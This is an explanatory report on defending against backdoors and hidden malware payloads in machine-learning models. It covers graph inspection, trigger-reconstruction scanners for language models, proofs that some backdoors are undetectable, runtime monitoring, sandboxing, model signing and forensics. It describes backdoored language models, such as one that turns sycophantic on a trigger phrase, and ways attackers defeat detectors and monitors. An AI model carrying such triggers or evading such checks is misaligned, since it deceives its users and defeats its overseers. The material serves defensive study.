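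Analysts can also look for harmful functions without finding the trigger. Milani Comparetti, Salvaneschi and colleagues, in *Identifying Dormant Functionality in Malware Programs*, note that running a program in a sandbox records only what it does during that run. Their tool, Reanimator, looks for functions that the program contains but has not used. In a set of slides, Zanero, one of its developers, lists four collections with almost 15,000 malware samples and reports that the tool revealed a lot of functionality that running them had not. Reanimator needs program code, so it could not examine a payload in a model's weights until someone extracted it.

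### Inspecting the model's graph

Part of the trigger may be in the model's graph instead of a program. To put it there, an attacker has to build the branch from arithmetic or add an unusual operation, and either method leaves a structure that an inspector can look for.

The conditional switch that Li and colleagues added to image classifiers consists of seven basic operations. A step before the switch resizes the picture to 160 × 160 pixels for the detector, whatever size the original model uses. The later design by Hua and colleagues uses a "greater than" operation to compare the detector's result with a threshold. In both designs, an inspector can find the added path by following the connections from the input.

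Antivirus scans can't replace this inspection. Li and colleagues submitted their altered apps to VirusTotal, which runs many antivirus engines, and none reported a problem. The researchers had changed the apps' models but not their code, which is what most engines examine.

Inspection is most reliable when the publisher says the model has a well-known architecture, because the inspector can compare its graph with the published design and question every extra operation. For a new architecture, the inspector has to judge what looks strange. Many legitimate networks also have parallel paths, and mixture-of-experts models compare scores to decide which blocks to use, so the inspector has to check what happens after a match, as with comparisons in ordinary code.

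A trigger can also be very small. One version of *PoTrojan*, by Zou and colleagues, adds a single unit that outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs exactly equals a stored number and 0 otherwise. Because that function is unusual enough to stand out, another version uses three units with a standard function that switches on at a threshold. Two of them receive the same values with opposite signs, so one switches on when the sum is at least the stored number and the other when it is at most that number. The third switches on only when both of the others do. *PoTrojan* leaves all the original weights unchanged, but comparing the model with the published architecture would still reveal the extra units.

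### Reconstructing triggers in language models

A behavioural backdoor that an attacker trains into existing weights adds no structure to the graph, so researchers try to reconstruct the trigger from the model itself. For language models, this long had little success. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, searching for triggers by gradually adjusting the input recovered about 16% of them, roughly the same as random guessing.

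Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner did much better by exploiting language models' tendency to memorise training examples. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how it works. The scanner gets the model to generate text, which may include some of the attacker's training examples, then looks for recurring phrases. It ranks these phrases by how they affect the model's output and attention.

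In tests on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models that gave a fixed response to their trigger. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. In a harder test, where the trigger made the model write insecure code, the scanner found a working trigger in most of the six models.

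The scanner works best when the trigger is a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's starting assumption on a backdoor that responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, however the user expressed it. The model generated 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. The researchers did not run the complete scanner, but its later steps can't rank a trigger that never appears in the generated text.

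Khilar's method does not run the suspect model at all. It requires the original model, which the inspector must trust, and a few harmless fine-tuned versions of it. For each token in the vocabulary, the method measures how strongly the changes in the suspect's early layers act on that token. These raw scores are not much use alone, because any fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens. In two unrelated harmless versions, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's score s with the average μ and standard deviation σ of the same token's scores in the harmless versions:

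z = (s − μ) / σ

The token with the highest z is the best candidate. One of the test models agreed with whatever answer the user suggested, right or wrong, when a question began with "Quartz ledger:". The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It ranked part of the real trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors, which were in two models with roughly 360 million weights each. A related detection test flagged none of six clean models.

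An attacker who knows the method can easily defeat it. When Khilar trained eight models with a penalty that kept the trigger's score low, the method recovered none of the triggers, while the backdoors always worked and the models' ordinary accuracy did not change. The tests also covered only small models and a simple artificial task. Other detectors that examine only the weights get worse as models grow. Their score on one measure of separating clean from altered models fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where 1.00 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

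A search for unusual internal components could also miss a trigger. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights in which a trigger switches the output language, and found that the trigger used some of the same components that normally represent French or German.

In a similar experiment, *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that distinguished prompts containing the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion weights. The features could be used to detect the trigger, but they did not control the response, since disabling many of them rarely stopped the model from switching languages. They are also of limited use for finding an unknown trigger, because the researchers needed prompts containing the trigger to identify them.

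### Which methods work on hidden code

Trigger-reconstruction methods look for inputs that change a model's output, or for signs that someone has trained the model to respond to such inputs. Hidden code can work without producing either. For example, the detector that Hua and colleagues added never affects the model's answer. An extractor that waits for a certain phrase in a prompt can check the text itself, without using the language model. Even a perfect backdoor scanner would find nothing wrong with the model in these two cases.

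| Method | Backdoor trained into the weights | Extractor with a plain check | Extractor with a keyed payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | Finds it only if a test happens to include the trigger | Same | Same |
| Forcing branches | Finds nothing, because there is no branch in the code | Can find the condition and run the payload | Can find the branch but not read the payload |
| Inspecting the graph | Finds nothing unless the attacker added operations | Finds any part of the trigger or extractor in the graph | Same, but can't read the payload |
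| Reconstructing the trigger | Finds many fixed phrases | Finds nothing if the output stays the same | Same |

StegoNet's fine-tuned rank trigger is a partial exception, because the retraining changes the model's scores, and a scanner could in principle detect that change. But the scanners described above look for trigger phrases in language models, not objects in pictures.

A user worried about hidden code should therefore start by checking the graph and the code, including any other software that reads the model.

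### What "undetectable" means in theory

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable. Their result is about classifiers whose answers an attacker can change. The attacker trains a classifier h and keeps a secret key. With the key, the attacker can take any input x and make a slightly different input x′ that gets the opposite answer. If the two possible answers are +1 and −1, then

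h(x′) = −h(x)

In the bank example, changing the last few digits of the requested loan amount could turn a rejection into an approval.

"Undetectable" has two meanings in the paper. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if a tester who can only give the classifier inputs and see its answers can't find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The proof uses digital signatures, short strings that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered classifier checks whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest and, if so, reverses its answer. Finding a triggering input without the key would mean forging a signature, which cryptographers believe is practically impossible. An attacker can add this kind of backdoor to any classifier, but the guarantee doesn't cover a tester who can inspect the network.

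White-box undetectability is much stronger. The tester has all the weights and the training data but still can't tell an altered classifier from one trained normally in a reasonable time. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this is possible for two simple kinds of model. One of them, Random Fourier Features, passes the data through a layer of random numbers and trains only what comes after it. The attacker trains the model as usual but replaces the random numbers with others that look just as random and contain the backdoor. Telling the two apart would require solving mathematical problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that researchers believe are too hard for any computer. The other proof covers networks with one hidden layer and assumes that a computer can't efficiently find certain faint patterns in noisy data.

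Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. Their proof supports this for a tester who can only query the classifier. For a tester who has the weights, the proof covers only two kinds of model, neither of which resembles a modern language model. Khilar cites later work that extends the result to larger image models and some deep networks, including one proof that holds even against a tester with unlimited computing power.

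Most backdoors in language models come from poisoned training data, and these proofs do not apply to them. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers attackers who control only the labels of the training examples. If the attacker's training procedure can teach a model to recognise triggers from a set of labelled examples, a defender with an equally large set can use the same procedure to train a model that recognises them too. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

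Kaneko confirmed this on language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the trigger depended on a single secret position in the input, and both failed when it depended on a much harder secret rule. The argument assumes that the defender already has examples of triggers, and getting them is often the main difficulty before deployment. It also excludes triggers that software outside the model computes.

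None of these proofs shows that an extractor, the script that turns weights into bytes and executes them, can be made undetectable. The backdoor in the paper by Goldwasser and colleagues only changes the model's answer and doesn't run a program. Their proofs show that altered weights can look like unaltered ones, but an extractor is equally visible whether or not the weights have been altered.

An attacker could put a signature check in the extractor so that it acts only on inputs the attacker has signed. Random testing would not find such an input. But an analyst who found the check could bypass it like any other plain check, unless the attacker had encrypted the payload with a key from somewhere else.

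## Monitoring a model in operation

A trigger missed in testing can still fire months after a model goes into service. To do lasting damage, the payload usually has to open files, start programs or contact other machines, all of which require the operating system. A defender can record these actions and block the ones that a model server never needs.

### The signs of an activation

In this example, a picture sent to a classifier matches the trigger, and the extractor rebuilds the payload and starts it. The table shows the traces each step may leave.

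| Step | Possible signal | What can record it | Innocent events that look similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights | A program reopens the model file after start-up, or copies weights from the graphics card to main memory | Linux Audit for the file, a profiler for the copy | A restart, a backup, an antivirus scan or saving a copy of the model |
| Assembling the payload | A slow answer, higher memory use or known malware in memory | The server's performance records, or a memory scanner such as YARA | A burst of requests, an unusually large picture or decompression |
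| Starting new code | A new process, a newly loaded library or text run as code | Linux Audit, Sysmon or Python's audit hooks | A worker restarting, a health check or a library loading late |
| Using files or the network | An unexpected file, name lookup or connection | Linux Audit, Sysmon or firewall logs | Log delivery, usage reports or software updates |

Linux Audit records chosen system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system. Microsoft's Sysmon records similar events on Windows. YARA searches files or memory for patterns from known malware. Python's audit hooks report events inside the Python interpreter, and a profiler measures what a program does as it runs.

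The first two steps are the hardest to observe. Once the server has loaded the weights, an extractor can read them from the server's own memory without a system call, so Linux Audit records nothing. A profiler could show weights leaving the graphics card, but running one all the time slows the server.

Response time is a weak clue to hidden code. Extraction took up to ten seconds in the face-recognition demonstration by Wang and colleagues, which would cause an obvious delay in a classifier that normally answers in a fraction of a second. But an extractor that runs in the background doesn't have to delay the answer. A memory scanner can detect the payload only while it is readable in memory. If that lasts ten seconds and the scanner runs once an hour, it has a one in 360 chance of catching it.

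The last two steps are easier to record because they normally require system calls. A Python payload is a partial exception, since it can run inside the server's existing process, where it may also be able to switch off the audit hooks. But it still needs system calls to open a file or a connection. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) likewise expect monitoring of the machine and its outbound traffic to catch actions at this level.

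No single event in the table proves an attack, so a monitoring tool should connect events by process and time. If legitimate software reopened the model file ten times a day and started 20 processes a day, at unrelated times, a process would start within ten seconds after the file was reopened only about once every six weeks. The real rate would be higher because restarting a server both reopens the file and starts processes, but administrators usually know when they have restarted one.

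### Why a quiet record is weak evidence

A year without suspicious events is reassuring only if a payload would probably have activated during that year. Let q be the chance, before monitoring starts, that a model carries a payload with a trigger. Let a be the chance that such a payload would have activated and left a record by now. After a record with no suspicious events, the chance that the model carries a payload is

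q(1 − a) / (1 − qa)

Suppose q is 1%. If a is 95%, a record with no suspicious activity lowers the chance of a hidden payload to about 0.05%. If a is only 10%, the chance is still 0.9%. If the payload is set to run on a date next year, a is zero and the chance stays at 1%, no matter how many months of records the company has.

The formula doesn't include the length of the record. A longer record helps only if the extra time makes an activation more likely, and the defender can't tell whether it does without knowing the trigger. Testing before deployment is limited in the same way.

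A change to the server can also make old records less relevant. If the company renames a machine, moves it to another country or connects a new camera, the condition for an environmental or input trigger may be met for the first time. A year without suspicious activity on a test machine is therefore poor evidence of how the model will behave on the machine that replaces it.

The record is still useful as a description of normal behaviour. If a server has made no outbound connections for a year, a single new one deserves investigation.

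### Limiting what the server may do

A defender who restricts what the server can do doesn't have to guess the trigger. If the operating system blocks the classifier from starting other programs, the block applies whatever the date or picture. This applies the principle of least privilege, which holds that a program should have only the permissions its task requires.

A company might use ResNet-50 to sort photographs of machine parts. A separate program, the gateway, receives photographs from the company's cameras, connects to the classifier, sends each photograph and gets a label back. The classifier has to read its 98 MB weights file, accept connections from the gateway and write short log messages. It doesn't need to start other programs (called child processes), open outbound connections or change its model files.

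The company runs the classifier in a container, which gives it a separate view of files and the network, or in a virtual machine. A virtual machine isolates the classifier better because it has its own kernel, the core of the operating system, while a container shares the kernel of the machine it runs on. The classifier uses its own account, which can read the model files but not change them. The model folder is also read-only inside the container, so the classifier can't change the files even if the account's permissions are wrong. The container holds only the passwords and documents that the classifier needs.

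A system-call filter deals with child processes. On Linux, a feature called seccomp lets a program give up the right to make certain system calls for as long as it runs. The order of the steps is important:

1. The server starts and loads its software libraries.
2. It applies the filter to all its threads, the parallel strands of work within a program.
3. It opens the downloaded model.

If the filter is applied before the model loads, it also restricts an extractor that runs during loading. The filter blocks requests to create a process or run another program, but allows new threads so that the server can handle several pictures at once. Some libraries finish loading only when they process their first picture, so the administrator may have to run a trusted model before applying the filter.

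The filter can't restrict which files a program opens, because it can read the numbers in a system call but not the file name, which is stored elsewhere in memory. The account's permissions and the read-only folder therefore have to protect the files.

A firewall lets the gateway connect to the classifier and receive answers over the same connection, but blocks every connection the classifier tries to open. The block has to include name lookups, because a payload can send out data inside the names it looks up. On a rented cloud server, the firewall should also block the internal address from which programs can obtain access keys.

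On this server, the payload that Liu and colleagues activated with a chessboard would be unable to access user data outside the container, fetch remote code or halt the machine.

The restrictions also make alerts more informative. Many programs on an ordinary computer start child processes for legitimate reasons, but this classifier should never start one, so a single blocked attempt is strong evidence of an attack or a configuration mistake.

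A payload can still misuse the access that the classifier needs by reading incoming pictures, returning wrong labels, slowing the server down or sending data out in the labels. A label chosen from 1,000 classes can carry about ten bits, so an attacker who can submit pictures and see the labels would need about 800,000 labels to obtain 1 MB, but only 13 to obtain a 16-character password at eight bits per character. The risk of this leak is small if all the pictures come from the company's own cameras, but larger for a public website.

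A flaw in the kernel could also let the payload escape from the container. If the classifier uses a graphics card, the filter has to allow requests to the card's driver, a large and complex program in which an attacker might find such a flaw.

The example works well because a classifier has a narrow job. A training server has to write new model files, and a coding agent has to run programs, so their administrators can't forbid these actions outright and can only restrict which files, programs and network addresses the software uses.

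### Integrity checks and signatures

The company can record a hash of each model file when it accepts the model and store the hashes where the classifier can't alter them. Before each start and at regular intervals, a separate program recomputes the hashes and compares them with the stored ones. This reveals any change since acceptance, but not a payload that was already there.

A digital signature links the hashes to a publisher. The main reason the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) gives for signing models is that the team that trains a model is usually not the team that deploys it. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for these signatures. The publisher hashes every file in the package, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest with a private key.

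The user's software checks the manifest's signature with the matching public key, then recomputes the files' hashes. If an attacker has replaced the weights file, its hash no longer matches the manifest. If the attacker has also changed the manifest to match, the signature check fails. The manifest can cover configuration files as well as weights, but not code that a script downloads later.

The user also has to check who signed the model. The attackers who copied the page for OpenAI's Privacy Filter model in May 2026 could have signed their package with their own key, and the signature would have been valid. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* presents a tool that compares a model's signature with the identity the user expects. If OpenAI signed its models and the user's software was set to require OpenAI's identity, the tool would reject the copy.

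A valid signature shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is harmless. In the usual threat model, the attacker is the publisher and can sign the malicious model. An honest publisher can also sign a model without knowing that someone else has hidden a payload in it.

Provenance, a record of where a model came from and how its publisher made it, can fill part of this gap. Google (2023) proposed protecting models with Sigstore's signatures and SLSA, a framework for recording how software was built. Maruseac and colleagues say that OpenSSF is working with the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, to add details such as training data and hardware to the signed package. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) aims to make such records tamper-proof.

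After an incident, these records could help a company find other models made from the same malicious original. But a publisher can sign a false account of how it trained a model, since the signature proves only who made the statement.

Signing can also conflict with neutralization, because reordering the weights changes the hashes. A company that does both should first verify the publisher's signature, then neutralize the model and sign the result with its own key. The classifier should accept only models with the company's signature.

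The same caution applies to the software that runs the model. Rahaman and colleagues point out that this software trusts its extensions, such as add-ons for particular hardware, and that a signature on an extension doesn't show what the extension does when it runs.

### What official guidance asks for

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) is the most detailed official advice on running someone else's model. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote it with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in four allied countries. CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) describes it as best practice for externally developed systems.

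*Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* addresses hidden payloads more directly, listing stegomalware as a separate risk. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) published the guidance in March 2026, and agencies from eight countries took part.

The US standards institute NIST (2026) has outlined security controls for predictive AI, such as a model that forecasts equipment failures. These controls would also suit the classifier in the example. NIST planned to publish a full draft by June 2026, but its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still had only the January outline when it was updated on 20 October 2026.

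MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that is still updated. OWASP, a non-profit organisation, publishes lists of common software security risks. Wood and Stringer note that supply-chain attacks are among OWASP's top ten risks for applications that use language models. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* links OWASP's entries to specific controls.

| Guidance | What it asks for |
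|---|---|
| NSA and CISA | Inspect imported models in a separate zone, run them in hardened containers or virtual machines, allow only approved network traffic, and verify signatures and checksums |
| NCSC-NZ | Use weights-only formats, keep a registry of approved model versions, give software minimal permissions, and monitor inputs and outputs |
| NIST | Give each inference service its own account with access only to the data, models and computing resources it needs, and monitor activity in real time |
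| OpenSSF | Sign all the files in a model package together and verify them before use |
| MITRE ATLAS, as reproduced by PromptRiskDB | Verify signatures and checksums, and scan pickle files |
| OWASP's risks, as applied by RAND | Review changes to model code and settings, and restrict a language model's access to networks and internal services |

These recommendations agree on checking where a model came from, but differ in how much they help against a malicious publisher. MITRE's *Embed Malware* covers malicious code in model files, and the only countermeasure ATLAS lists for it is code signing, according to PromptRiskDB's *Embed Malware*. Code signing stops someone from tampering with a trusted publisher's model, but it doesn't stop a malicious publisher from signing a malicious model. The isolation and network limits NSA recommends would help in both cases.

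NCSC-NZ acknowledges that hashes and signatures can't reveal changes made before publication. It suggests watching for unusual outputs, which might reveal a behavioural backdoor. Watching outputs would miss hidden code that leaves them unchanged, so the company running the model also needs to record processes, files and network connections.

NCSC-NZ recommends fine-tuning, pruning or compressing the model to disrupt embedded malware, but warns that this often reduces performance. Reordering the weights largely avoids this loss. The guidance also advises users to test AI security tools before relying on them, because their effectiveness can be hard to verify.

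NIST's outline includes a control for preventing data theft, but its discussion focuses on attackers who extract information about the model or its training data. A company worried about hidden code should extend the control to block unnecessary outbound connections, whatever data they might carry.

RAND recommends integrity checks during design, development, deployment and operation. For the classifier, this means repeating them after every update and restart.

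### Evidence to preserve after an alert

If the filter blocks the classifier's attempt to start a program, the administrator should disconnect the machine from the network but leave it switched on, because shutting it down erases its memory. The payload may be readable in memory for only a few seconds.

The administrator can also set up the system to save the process's memory automatically. The kernel can hold the refused request instead of ending the process, while another program copies the memory. If the classifier runs in a virtual machine, the administrator can pause the machine and save its memory and disk. The copy may leave out memory on the graphics card, which requires a separate tool to save.

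| Evidence | What it may reveal |
|---|---|
| The last input and those before it | An input trigger, or the source of a decryption key |
| The memory of the server process | The rebuilt payload, its key or the extractor's current state |
| Date, time, location, machine name, account and installed software | An environmental trigger, or the source of a key |
| Running processes and network connections | What the payload did and which machines it tried to reach |
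| The complete model package, its signature and the software versions | The encoding and the extractor, and who else may have the same model |
| System, firewall and application logs | The order of events |

The triggering input is easy to lose, because many servers discard pictures after classifying them. At one 100 KB picture every three seconds, a day's pictures take up only 2.9 GB. The company should save the exact files, because compressing a picture again could change the classifier's scores enough to stop a sensitive trigger from firing. If the pictures show people, the company should also restrict access to the files and delete them when it no longer needs them.

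An analyst may need more than the last picture to set off a trigger again. The face trigger that Wang and colleagues built counted matches over several pictures, so an analyst would need the whole sequence, including any pictures that lowered the counter.

The state of the machine is just as important for a keyed payload. If someone had recorded the folder and program names on a machine where the encrypted Gauss module opened, Kaspersky's analysts could have calculated its key. After an activation, the affected company may have the only machine that can supply the key, so the company should save a full copy of the machine before reinstalling or renaming anything.

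The NSA recommends logging inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, and storing the logs where nobody can change them. It also recommends keeping hashes and encrypted copies of each release, which would let an analyst check whether the model had changed since the company accepted it.

NSA also advises companies to prepare to restore the last known good version quickly. The administrator should save the evidence first, because restoring an earlier version may overwrite it. If the earlier version came from the same publisher, it needs inspection too, because it may contain the same payload, not yet triggered.

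With a complete copy, an analyst can try to repeat the activation on an isolated machine. Suppose the trigger requires both a certain picture and a certain machine name. The analyst can test the original picture and a different one, each with the original name and a new name. If the payload activates only with the original picture and the original name, both are part of the condition. If it doesn't activate in any of the four tests, the copy may lack something else, such as the original date or the value of a counter. The saved memory is then the best place to look for the payload.
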